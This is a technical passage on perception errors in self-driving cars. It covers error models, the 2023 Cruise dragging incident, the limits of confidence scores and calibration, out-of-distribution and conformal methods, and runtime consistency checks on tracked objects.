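The second part gives each detected object a position error. If r and θ are the object's true distance and direction, and r′ and θ′ are the perceived ones, the model draws r′/r and θ′ − θ from a two-dimensional normal distribution. Its two means, two spreads and one correlation bring the total to seven parameters per condition. Many conditions have few examples, so Piazzoni and colleagues smoothed the estimates with those of neighbouring grid cells.

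The chain separates how often a module misses an object from how long the misses last. While the condition stays the same, the long-run detection rate is a₀₁ / (a₀₁ + a₁₀), and the average gap between detections is 1/a₀₁ frames. Both versions of the stopped-car example above have a detection rate of 90%, but the average gap is 1.1 frames in one and 10 in the other. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) sets these two properties by hand in an earlier model, with average times in a state of up to 10 seconds, to test how a car responds to gaps of different lengths.

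Piazzoni and colleagues fitted the newer model to three sets of sensors: a front camera alone, lidar alone, and camera, lidar and radar together. They then ran Apollo's driving software 500 times with each set in three simulated scenarios. With the camera model, the car came within 1 metre of a pedestrian who stepped into the road in 99.2% of runs. It came that close to an obstacle in 61.6% of runs when following a slow vehicle, and in 59.0% when the scenario included both the vehicle and the pedestrian. The car never came that close with the lidar model or the combined-sensor model.

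The car failed to stop because the camera's large position errors kept the driving software from recognising the coming collision. The camera's detection rate did not predict this failure. For objects straight ahead, it fell more slowly with distance than that of the other two setups, and in the first scenario the camera detected the pedestrian about as often as they did. This supports testing perception and planning together, although it is stronger evidence about Apollo's camera software than about cameras in general.

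The model leaves out several errors that matter here. It starts from real objects and determines whether each one is reported, so it never produces a detection where there is no object, and it does not change an object's class. Its conditions do not include weather. Engineers could add it, but a grid reaching 100 metres would already have 480 conditions and 3,360 parameters, and even just splitting the conditions into dry and wet would double both numbers.

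The model also captures persistence only partly. Each state in the chain depends only on the previous frame, so a miss that has lasted ten frames is no more likely to continue than one that has just begun. But an unfamiliar vehicle might stay undetected for as long as it is in view, in which case the model would underestimate how often long gaps occur. Within a condition, the random part of the modeled position error is independent from frame to frame, so it is easier to average away than a real error that persists. The fitted chain also cannot describe gaps shorter than half a second, because that is the interval between nuScenes annotations.

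Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge that full validation would require physical tests to show that a car behaves the same with the model as with the real module. Without such tests, a model of this kind is better suited to finding which errors a planner handles badly than to estimating how often a vehicle will crash.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the lane of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and then dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. The table combines Exponent's *Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2023) with the timeline in Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

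| Time from the taxi's impact | On the road | In the taxi's software |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian | Correct detections and tracks of both |
| −2.0 s | The pedestrian is on the Nissan | The pedestrian's track ends, then returns intermittently |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane | No command to brake |
| −0.25 s | She lies in front of the taxi | Commands to steer and brake for an unidentified obstacle |
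| 0 s | The front bumper hits her at about 30 km/h | The software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops | A less severe collision response is active |
| 1.83 s | The taxi moves again and drags her | A pullover manoeuvre begins |
| 5.8 s | A rear wheel turns out of step with the others | The software detects the mismatch and orders a stop |
| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest | No track of the pedestrian |

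The software's response to a collision depended partly on where the impact had occurred, which it worked out from the object's track just before the collision. At that moment the taxi's own body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar sensors, which detected only her raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane. The track therefore placed her at the taxi's side, so the software treated the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over. For a frontal collision with a pedestrian, it would have stopped and stayed where it was.

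Exponent concluded that the intermittent classification of the pedestrian did not contribute to the pullover, because the software treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a pedestrian. This cautious rule removed the danger of a wrong class but not of a wrong position. A map error also contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the map misplaced the lane's edge.

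The investigators disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided the first impact. Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman, using figures from Exponent's report, argues that it could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. He also criticises the software for losing track of a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit a few feet away. The decision to move again was a separate error. Exponent itself says an attentive human driver would not have continued without finding out what had happened.

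The case shows how perception can fail without a sensor fault. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so replacing a sensor with an identical one would not have helped. A left-side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the taxi came to rest, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. The failure was not purely a learned error, because lidar coverage and the map also played a part, and the choice between front and side may not have been learned, since a wrong track was enough to make it wrong.

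Another taxi with the same software would have been no safer. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that all 950 driving systems it covers had the defect. Cruise calculated that the defect could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That rate mostly reflects how rarely the hazardous situation occurs, which the recall describes as following a collision with a pedestrian who is low on the ground in the taxi's path. It does not give the probability of a wrong response after such a collision. Cruise's remedy was a software update that, according to the company, would have kept the taxi still.

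A check for a conventional sensor fault finally stopped the taxi, which could otherwise have continued its pullover for up to 100 feet (about 30 metres). According to the report by Cruise's law firm, quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn’t Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* (2024), the left rear wheel was spinning on the pedestrian's leg at a different speed from the other wheels, and a diagnostic indicated a failed wheel speed sensor. Stopping was the right action, even though the sensor was working.

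## Why confidence scores mislead when the module is wrong

Nobody can list every scene that might confuse a vision network, so a sign of failure in the network's own output would be useful. The confidence score is the obvious candidate because every detection has one. If wrong detections reliably scored lower than correct ones, a controller could remove them by discarding every detection below a threshold.

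### Where the score comes from

For each candidate object and class, the last layer of a detector computes a number called a logit, which can have any value. The detector then converts the logit z to a number between 0 and 1. Many detectors, including the YOLO family of fast camera detectors, apply the sigmoid function to each class separately:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of 2.94 gives 0.95. Other detectors use the softmax function, which makes the scores of all classes add up to 1:

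score of class i = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Both functions only rescale the logits, so neither adds information about how closely the image resembles the training data. Softmax also divides a total of 1 among the classes the network was trained on, even when the object belongs to none of them. Many detectors include a "background" class for this reason, but the network won't necessarily assign an unfamiliar object to it.

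### What calibration measures

A module is well calibrated if its scores match the share of its detections that are correct. For example, about 80% of the detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an engineer sorts N detections into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its accuracy, the share that is correct:

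ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − average score_b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b, so a bin with more detections has more weight.

Suppose a detector gives 10,000 detections a score of 0.95, and 9,500 of them are correct. All 10,000 fall into one bin, where score and accuracy are equal, so the calibration error is zero. The table splits the same detections by weather.

| Weather | Detections | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy | Score minus accuracy |
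|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,000 | 8,820 | 180 | 98% | −3 points |
| Fog | 1,000 | 680 | 320 | 68% | +27 points |
| Both | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% | 0 points |

All 10,000 detections have the same score, so no threshold can separate the 500 errors from the correct detections. A threshold of 0.9 lets every error through, while a threshold of 0.96 removes every detection. Fog accounts for a tenth of the detections but 64% of the errors. Calibration describes the detections as a group, so it doesn't show how reliable a single detection is in the weather where the controller has to act on it.

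Measured calibration also depends on what counts as correct. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of PETR, a multi-camera 3D object detector. When a detection counted as correct if its centre was close enough to a real object's, the calibration error was 8.6%. When detections instead received partial credit that fell to zero at 2 metres from the real object's centre, the error was 27.2%. A high score from this detector is therefore better evidence that an object exists than that its position is accurate.

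### Missed objects have no score

Missed detections have no confidence score, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, so the calibration error leaves them out. A detector can therefore miss far more objects while its calibration improves.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) observed this in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*. They trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of recorded drives, and tested them on images of fog, rain, snow and night from another collection, ACDC. The table shows the results for one detector, YOLOv8m.

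| Measure | Clear day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| Share of its pedestrian detections that were correct | 74% | 78% |
| Share of real pedestrians that it found | 54% | 32% |

The detector's performance fell by 53% at night on the usual measure of overall accuracy, which combines correctness and completeness. The day and night images came from different collections, so darkness may not explain the whole drop. A controller that received only the detections and their scores would have had no sign that the detector had missed two-thirds of the pedestrians.

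A low calibration error can also mislead because detectors produce many candidates with scores near zero. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) kept every detection that scored at least 0.001, about 153 per image on BDD100K. The clear training images that Mahin and colleagues used contain about 13 labelled road users each. Most of the extra candidates are false, so a score near zero is correct for them. If 90% of a detector's outputs are like this and the other 10% have scores that are wrong by 0.2, the calibration error is only 0.02. Beemelmanns and colleagues avoid this problem by discarding detections below a threshold and averaging the results for thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60.

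### Why a network can be certain and wrong

Networks give overconfident scores partly because of how they are trained. Training usually minimises a loss of −ln(p), where p is the score the network gives to the correct answer. The loss is 0.051 at a score of 0.95 and 0.001 at 0.999. Once the network classifies a training image correctly, training can reduce the loss further by enlarging the logits, which raises the score without changing the answer. This pushes scores towards 1 on images the network has already learned, and scores on new images rise too. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) used a classifier that was right on 99.7% of its training images but on only 93.7% of new images from the same collection. Scores that matched its accuracy on the training images would be too high for the new ones.

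Networks also extrapolate with high confidence. Many of them consist of functions that are linear in pieces, so if an input x moves far enough from the training data in a fixed direction, each logit eventually follows a straight line:

z(t·x) = a·t + b, for large t

The logits of different classes usually have different slopes a, so as the input becomes stranger, the gap between the highest logit and the others keeps growing and the softmax score approaches 1. With two classes, a gap of 3 gives a score of 0.953, and a gap of 6 gives 0.998. Pixel values have an upper limit, so real images never reach this extreme, and the argument doesn't predict the score for a particular foggy image. But it shows that a standard network has no built-in tendency to give unfamiliar inputs lower confidence scores.

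A third cause is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in use and those in the training data. In the weather example, the detector is well calibrated only because 10% of its detections come from fog. If half of them did, accuracy would be 83% and the score would be 12 points too high. If all of them did, the score would be 27 points too high. The network would not have changed, and an engineer who had measured its calibration on the original mixture would not know that anything was wrong.

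### What recent tests of detectors found

Researchers first studied these effects mostly in image classifiers. Detectors also have problems with position and missed objects, and recent tests show that a change in conditions does not affect all of them equally.

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested the camera detector PETR and a lidar detector on nuScenes and on MultiCorrupt, a version of nuScenes with ten kinds of artificial camera and lidar corruption, each at three levels of severity. Both detectors were poorly calibrated even on the normal data, and the corruptions raised their calibration error further, on average from 8.6% to 13.0% for PETR and from 15.5% to 22.5% for the lidar detector.

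In the test by Mahin and colleagues, the three YOLO detectors had calibration errors of about 0.02 or less in every condition. The error for Faster R-CNN, an older design that proposes regions and then classifies them, rose from 0.20 on clear days to 0.28 in rain. The error for DETR, which uses the transformer design common in language models, rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. But their DETR was already much less accurate than the other detectors in clear weather, so its result may reflect poor training more than the design.

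Confidence scores can also be too low. Taylor and colleagues trained a second model to estimate the probability that each YOLO detection was a real object. On new BDD100K images, its calibration error was 0.11 percentage points. But on foggy images from DAWN, a small collection of traffic photographs taken in bad weather, 17% of the detections it gave a probability of about 9% were real. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors under changed conditions, describes scores that are too high and too low, and notes that the errors can vary with an object's class and size. A designer therefore can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount from all of them in bad weather.

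### Recalibrating the score

The simplest remedy is temperature scaling. An engineer divides every logit by a temperature T, chosen so that the scores fit a set of labelled detections. A temperature above 1 moves scores towards 0.5. The method needs no retraining and almost no computing power, but it relies on the labelled detections coming from the same conditions in which the module is used.

Temperature scaling fails in the weather example. The best temperature for the mixture of clear and foggy detections is 1, which changes nothing, because the scores are already perfectly calibrated overall. Fog alone would need a temperature of about 3.9 to lower the score from 0.95 to 0.68, and clear weather alone would need about 0.76 to raise it to 0.98. A single temperature also keeps detections in the same order, so it cannot move a wrong detection below a correct one that had a lower score.

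Isotonic regression is more flexible. It uses labelled data to fit a curve from raw scores to corrected ones, requiring only that the curve never falls. Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each object class. The table gives the calibration errors of their two detectors, in per cent.

| Correction | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
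| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| One temperature for all classes | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| Isotonic regression for each class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| The same, with a measure of familiarity | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Beemelmanns and colleagues say that ordinary recalibration works little better than none on corrupted data. Their figures support this only for the camera detector with a single correction for all classes. Isotonic regression for each class removed much of the calibration error even on corrupted data. But the remaining error was more than twice as large as on normal data for the camera and almost four times as large for the lidar, so an engineer who had checked only normal data would have underestimated it.

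The last row of the table shows the method proposed by Beemelmanns and colleagues. These detectors compute an internal list of 256 numbers for each candidate object. The method models how these numbers are distributed for correct detections in the training data, then adjusts a new candidate's score according to how well its numbers fit that distribution. The gain was small on corrupted data but larger for the camera detector trained and calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore. In that test, the error was 10.1% without correction, 5.1% with isotonic regression and 3.6% with their method.

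Recalibration can make the confidence score for a doubtful pedestrian detection more accurate. It leaves the detections almost unchanged, though, so it can't add a pedestrian that the detector missed.

### Asking several networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, often from different random starting values. The system averages their outputs and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. This assumes that the networks disagree when they are wrong, but networks trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

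Detectors pose a further difficulty because the system must first decide which boxes from different networks refer to the same object. Beemelmanns and colleagues trained six copies of each detector and grouped boxes that lay close together. Calibration error rose slightly, from 8.6% to 9.1% for the camera and from 15.5% to 16.0% for the lidar. Average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, fell from 38.3% to 33.2% for the camera and from 54.5% to 50.8% for the lidar. They blame the grouping step, which merged neighbouring objects such as traffic cones and barriers in crowded scenes.

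The method also discarded any box that only one network had produced. This removes many false detections, but if only one of the six networks detects a pedestrian, the combined result omits her. A designer who is more worried about missed objects could keep the single box and treat it as doubtful.

This is weak evidence against ensembles in general, because a better way of matching boxes might change the result. Beemelmanns and colleagues did not report how the ensembles performed on corrupted data, where a warning would matter most. Running six networks also takes roughly six times the computing power of one, which is hard to justify in a vehicle without a clear benefit.

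### Detecting unfamiliar input

Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, is to reject inputs that do not resemble the training data. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most of this research is on detecting new classes of object, and less is on detecting changed conditions. In driving examples from Ferreira and colleagues, a dog on the road is a new class to a network trained without dog labels, while fog changes how familiar objects look. They also describe a case in between, in which a known class has unusual features, such as an overturned truck or, for a network trained on summer images, pedestrians in winter clothes.

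Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should reject wrong outputs rather than unfamiliar inputs, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. In the weather example, a perfect fog detector would reject all 1,000 detections made in fog. This would remove 320 errors but also 680 correct detections, and it would leave the 180 errors made in clear weather.

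Guérin and colleagues measured the difference by simulating a perfect detector of unfamiliar input. They tested two classifiers on three collections of ordinary images, pairing each collection with nine kinds of unfamiliar input. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the perfect detector still let through more than 7% of the classifiers' errors in most cases, because those errors occurred on familiar images. It let through a larger share when the unfamiliar images had changed brightness, blur or coarser pixels.

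They also question whether anyone can say where unfamiliar input begins. One classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% when they doubled the brightness of the images, and to 55.2% when they tripled it. If the doubled brightness counts as unfamiliar, a perfect detector of unfamiliar input rejects about four correct answers for every wrong one. If it does not, the detector accepts all of these images, and the classifier's error rate is about three times the original. These tests used small images with one object each, so the percentages do not carry over to road scenes, but the difference between unfamiliar input and wrong answers still applies there.

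Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested both ideas on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their input monitor measured four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels are. It rejected images with values that were rare in the training data. Their error monitor rejected detections when numbers inside the network fell outside the ranges seen for correct detections. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported a false one. Each figure in the table is a percentage of all images in its row.

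| Images | With an error | Errors caught, input monitor | Correct images rejected, input monitor | Errors caught, error monitor | Correct images rejected, error monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2 | 4.1 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Light fog | 24.2 | 8.9 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Dense fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |

On unaltered images, the two monitors caught about the same number of errors, but the error monitor rejected fewer than half as many images that the network got right. This supports the argument of Guérin and colleagues. In dense fog, however, the error monitor caught only about a quarter of the errors, while the input monitor caught almost all of them. The network was right on 71% of the foggy images, but the input monitor rejected 95% of them, which is close to switching the network off whenever there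 is fog. The blurred images, on which the network made more errors, mostly passed the input monitor, probably because their four properties stayed within the usual range.

Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rate acceptable because such conditions are rare. It may be acceptable for an aircraft that can break off its approach, but a car may have to drive through fog for hours. They also conclude that the system would reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use, even with several monitors combined. Guérin and two of his 2022 co-authors contributed to this later work, which keeps input monitors as a first stage but judges them by the errors they catch. One advantage of an input monitor over any score is that it can reject an image in which the network has detected nothing.

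### Guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from an error rate that the designer is willing to accept and uses labelled data to find a setting that meets it. One version, conformal risk control, can limit the share of objects that a detector misses. Suppose that there are n labelled images and that R(τ) is the average share of objects missed when the score threshold is τ. The designer chooses the highest threshold for which

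n/(n + 1) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the acceptable share. The term 1/(n + 1) allows for the possibility that the detector will miss everything in the next image. With 100 labelled images and a limit of 20%, the detector may miss at most 19.2% of the objects on average in those images.

The method then guarantees that the expected share of missed objects in a new image is at most α. This holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, provided the new image is exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that every ordering of the combined set is equally likely. A car that has just driven into a fog bank violates this condition, because its next thousand images will all be foggy.

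The guarantee is also an average, so it can hold overall but fail in one kind of weather. Taylor and colleagues set a limit of 20% on missed objects and applied a single threshold to all the DAWN images. In fog, the detector missed 25.1% of the objects and exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, it missed between 18.8% and 19.4%, but made 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image.

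The trade-off between missed objects and false detections was much worse on BDD100K. A threshold chosen on clear days let the detector miss 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds for night conditions brought the share of missed objects back within the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image, far more than a planner could treat as real obstacles. The limit could not be made much stricter than 20%, because 11% to 18% of objects received no detection even at the lowest score that Taylor and colleagues kept.

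Separate thresholds also require the car to know which weather it is in. Taylor and colleagues tried to identify this from the camera images, but their estimators could not reliably distinguish fog from other conditions. The limit also treats all objects alike, so a distant parked car counts as much as a child in front of the bumper. A designer could instead count only errors on objects in the car's path, for example, but would then need enough labelled images of such objects in every condition.

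### What a controller may use a score for

A score can help to rank detections from the same module under the same conditions, and a tracker can use it to decide how much weight to give a new detection. It can also help to set a threshold according to the cost of each error. Taylor and colleagues derive such a rule. If p is the probability that a detection is real, and a designer would accept λ false detections to avoid one miss, keeping the detection has an expected cost of 1 − p and dropping it has an expected cost of λ·p. The system should therefore keep it when

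p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

For λ = 10, the threshold is about 9%, but 17% of the detections near that threshold in the DAWN fog were real. Dropping one of these would have an expected loss of 1.7, compared with 0.83 for keeping it, so the rule would wrongly discard detections just below the threshold. Anyone who uses a score this way needs to check its calibration separately for each class and each important condition.

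A low score can also be a reason for caution, such as slowing down while another sensor confirms the object. But a high score does not make it safe to skip a plausibility check or ignore a sensor that disagrees. In the example, all 320 errors in fog scored 0.95.

A controller also should not treat scores from successive frames as independent, because learned errors tend to persist. If the errors were independent, two detections with scores of 0.95 would suggest an error probability of 0.05², or 0.25%. But if the same patch of fog causes the same false detection in both frames, the probability stays at 32%. For the same reason, an engineer cannot convert a score into a failure rate for a safety calculation.

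A controller needs positive evidence from another source before it treats an empty list of detections as a clear road. Lidar reflections from the road surface are one example, because an obstacle would block them.

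## Checking tracked objects against time and physics

A confidence score is based on a single moment, but a tracker also records where each object was earlier. Checks against that record and against physics take little computing power, often need no second sensor, and work the same way whichever network produced the detections.

### Prediction and gating

Before each new frame, the tracker predicts where every object should be. The simplest prediction assumes constant velocity. For example, an object 30 metres ahead that is moving away at 5 metres per second should be 30.5 metres ahead a tenth of a second later. The residual r is the difference between the measured position z and the predicted position ẑ:

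r = z − ẑ

The size of a residual means little without the uncertainty of the two positions. A residual of 1 metre is ordinary for a distant lorry in a camera image but suspicious for a nearby car measured by lidar. The tracker therefore divides the residual along each axis by its standard deviation σ, which covers the uncertainty of both the prediction and the measurement. If the errors along the two axes are independent, the normalised square is

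d² = r_x²/σ_x² + r_y²/σ_y²

If the errors also follow a normal distribution, d² follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. In that case, 99% of correct detections have a value below

−2 · ln(1 − 0.99) = 9.21

Gating means refusing to match a detection to a track when d² exceeds this threshold. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per axis, a detection 1.6 metres from the predicted position has d² = 1.6²/0.5² = 10.24, so the tracker rejects it. The gate in this example is a circle around the predicted position with a radius of about 1.5 metres.

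The threshold also rejects 1% of correct detections, which at ten frames a second is one every ten seconds for each object. This usually does little harm because the tracker coasts, meaning it continues the track from its prediction until the next match.

The uncertainty of the prediction grows while a track coasts, and the gate widens with it. Once the standard deviation reaches 0.8 metres, the same 1.6-metre jump gives a value of 4 and passes. The wider gate lets the tracker recover an object that swerved, but it also lets in a false position that lasts long enough. The A330's filter similarly let in a second spike once its memory period had ended.

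Gating also misses errors that grow slowly. If the reported position drifts by 10 centimetres per frame, every residual stays well inside the gate, and the tracker gradually adds a false 1 metre per second to the object's speed.

### Confirmation over several frames

A detection that matches no existing track may be a new object or a false detection. The tracker opens a tentative track for it and confirms the track only after further detections. If confirmation requires detections in three consecutive frames at ten frames a second, it comes 0.2 seconds after the first detection. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres in that time.

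Requiring three detections in a row removes many false detections if they are independent. Suppose a detector falsely reports an object at a given place in 5% of frames. The probability of three false reports in a row is then 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But a learned detector's errors tend to persist, and if each false report has an 80% chance of recurring in the next frame, the probability rises to 0.05 × 0.8², or 3.2%.

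For a real object, the delay depends on how reliably the detector finds it. If misses are independent, an object detected in 90% of frames needs 3.7 frames on average to produce three detections in a row. An object detected in half of the frames needs 14 on average, so confirmation comes 1.3 seconds after it enters the view, when the car has travelled 26 metres. Detectors tend to find half-hidden pedestrians only intermittently, and the car needs to brake early for them.

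A running score is less strict than a rule about consecutive frames. In the roadside system of Geissler and colleagues, each detection raises a track's score and each miss lowers it, and the tracker confirms the track when the score passes a threshold. The system assigns an existence probability of 0.9 to a new tentative track and 0.99 to a confirmed one. A planner could, for example, stop accelerating for a tentative track and brake hard only for a confirmed one.

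### Limits on motion, size and class

A track can pass the gate and still describe something impossible, such as a pedestrian moving at motorway speed. The table shows limits from two monitoring systems.

| Quantity | Limit | System |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 80 m/s | Geissler and colleagues |
| Length, width, height | 25 m, 5 m, 5 m | Geissler and colleagues |
| Height above the road | 3 m | Geissler and colleagues |
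| Speed of an object less than 2 m long and wide | 20 m/s | Geissler and colleagues |
| Acceleration or braking | 7 m/s² | Buerkle and colleagues |
| Turn rate | 90° in 0.2 s | Buerkle and colleagues |

When an object exceeds a general limit, Geissler and colleagues multiply the belief in its existence by e^(−excess/limit) rather than deleting it. An object at 100 metres per second (360 kilometres per hour) exceeds the speed limit of 80 metres per second by 20, so its factor is e^(−20/80), or 0.78. The system also reduces belief in objects off the road, with a factor of 0.37 for an object 3.5 metres from the nearest road square on the map. This suppresses ghosts beside a motorway but would be a poor rule for a pedestrian about to step off the pavement.

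The acceleration limit is loose for a different reason. Buerkle and colleagues calculate acceleration from two successive speed measurements, so errors in both affect the result. If each speed is uncertain by 1 metre per second, the smallest sudden speed error that the limit can expose over a time step δt is

7·δt + √2 · 1 metres per second

For a step of 0.1 seconds this is 2.1 metres per second, an apparent acceleration of 21 metres per second squared. The margin prevents false alarms when a car ahead makes an emergency stop, but the check's sensitivity then depends mostly on the quality of the speed measurement rather than on physical limits.

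The limit for small objects combines size and speed because some sensors can't identify classes reliably. A motorcycle on a motorway can violate this limit if another vehicle partly hides the motorcycle, so that it appears shorter than 2 metres. Geissler and colleagues expect such cases to be brief. Their system treats the object's existence as unknown rather than concluding that it doesn't exist.

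*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan et al., 2020) requires an object to keep the same class as long as it keeps the same identifier. If the class differs in one frame, the paper's software proposes the object's most frequent class. This corrects a pedestrian mislabeled as a road sign for one frame, but it would also replace a correct label if the detector had been wrong in most of the earlier frames.

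### Rules in temporal logic

As the number of checks grows, it becomes harder to see exactly what each one requires. Temporal logic is a notation for rules about sequences of events. It adds operators such as "always", "previously" and "until" to ordinary logic, and a program can turn its rules directly into monitors. Most versions describe a fixed set of signals, such as one speed and one temperature, but the number of objects a detector reports can change from frame to frame. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses an extension that can refer to every object in a frame and compare it with objects in other frames.

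One of their rules concerns consistent detections. If an object has a score above 0.8 and is not near the edge of the image, the same object must also have been in the previous frame with a score above 0.7. In slightly simplified symbols:

∀a: (P(a) > 0.8 ∧ inside(a)) ⇒ previous(∃b: b = a ∧ P(b) > 0.7)

∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", ⇒ means "implies" and ∃ means "there is". P is the confidence score, and b = a means the tracker has given both detections the same identifier. The edge condition reduces false alarms from objects that pass in or out of view.

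The PerceMon software checks rules like this one as each frame arrives. It keeps recent frames in a buffer whose length depends on the rule. This rule needs only the current frame and the previous one. For each new frame, the software selects the objects to which the rule applies and looks for their identifiers in the previous frame. Suppose a pedestrian's scores in three successive frames are 0.86, 0.55 and 0.84. The second frame causes no alarm, because the rule does not apply to a score of 0.55. The third frame causes one, because the previous score was below 0.7.

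The monitor therefore raises the alarm only when the pedestrian returns, and never does if she stays undetected. A second rule could require every object in the previous frame to be present in the current one. Rules can also refer to future frames, but the monitor must then wait for those frames before giving a result.

A correct detector can still violate these rules. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van may first appear in the middle of the image, with no earlier detection. Another of the PerceMon rules requires an object's box in the image to overlap its previous box by at least 30%, which can fail when the car turns. If the car turns at 30 degrees per second and the camera records ten frames per second, the view shifts by 3 degrees per frame. A pedestrian half a metre wide at 20 metres covers only 1.4 degrees, so her boxes would not overlap even if she stood still. Comparing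 positions on the ground, corrected for the car's own motion, avoids this problem.

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran the rules on the output of a YOLO detector and a tracker in CARLA, a driving simulator. One scene had a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road after sunset, and another had a half-hidden pedestrian suddenly crossing. They measured computing time but not how many errors the rules caught. The consistency rule took an average of 7 microseconds per frame with two objects, 14 with five and 540 with ten. At ten frames a second, 540 microseconds is about half a per cent of the time between frames. But the time rose almost fortyfold between five objects and ten, while comparing all pairs should take about four times as long, so computing time at a busy junction needs to be measured separately.

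These rules all depend on quantities that someone has defined, such as a score or a box. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, instead apply temporal rules to embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to summarise sensor data. Their monitor doesn't need a separate module to extract each quantity, but it relies on a learned representation that may be wrong in an unfamiliar scene. They report strong agreement with the true outcomes in several robot manipulation tasks.

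### Assertions based on known errors

A designer can also start from a detector's known mistakes and write model assertions to catch them. A model assertion is a function that checks a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for the severity of a suspected error. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues wrote several for vehicle detectors, each in at most 60 lines of code. For each assertion, they then checked 50 random flagged samples by hand.

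| Assertion | What it flags | Flagged samples with a detector error |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | An object that disappears and soon returns | 96% |
| Appear | An object that is present only briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | Lidar and camera detections that do not match | 98% |

With 50 samples, a result of 88% is compatible with a true value between about 76% and 94%. The first three rows come from a detector trained on still images and run on video of one street at night, which makes flicker likely. Kang and colleagues left out the flicker assertion for the nuScenes recordings because two frames a second were too few.

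The assertions also caught errors that a score threshold would have let through. Some of the wrong boxes scored higher than 94% of all boxes in the video. However, the percentages in the table show how many alarms were justified, not how many errors caused an alarm. A vehicle that the detector missed in every frame would trigger neither the flicker nor the appear assertion.

Assertions may be more useful for improving a detector than for overruling it on the road. When an object disappears for one frame of a recording, the software can estimate its position from the frames before and after. A moving car can't do the same because it does not yet have the later frame. Kang and colleagues used such corrections to retrain the street-video detector on 1,000 frames without new human labels, and its accuracy on the usual overall measure rose from 34.4% to 49.9%.

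Hand-written assertions miss errors that nobody thought to describe. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) describe Fixy, which learns from labelled recordings how common each box volume and speed is for each class, then ranks tracks by how unusual their values are. To test it on a lidar detector, they removed every error that the flicker, appear and multibox assertions had found and checked the ten most suspicious remaining tracks in each of five scenes. Of these, 82% were real errors, compared with 42% for a method that selects detections with uncertain scores. Some of the errors Fixy found had confidence scores as high as 95%.

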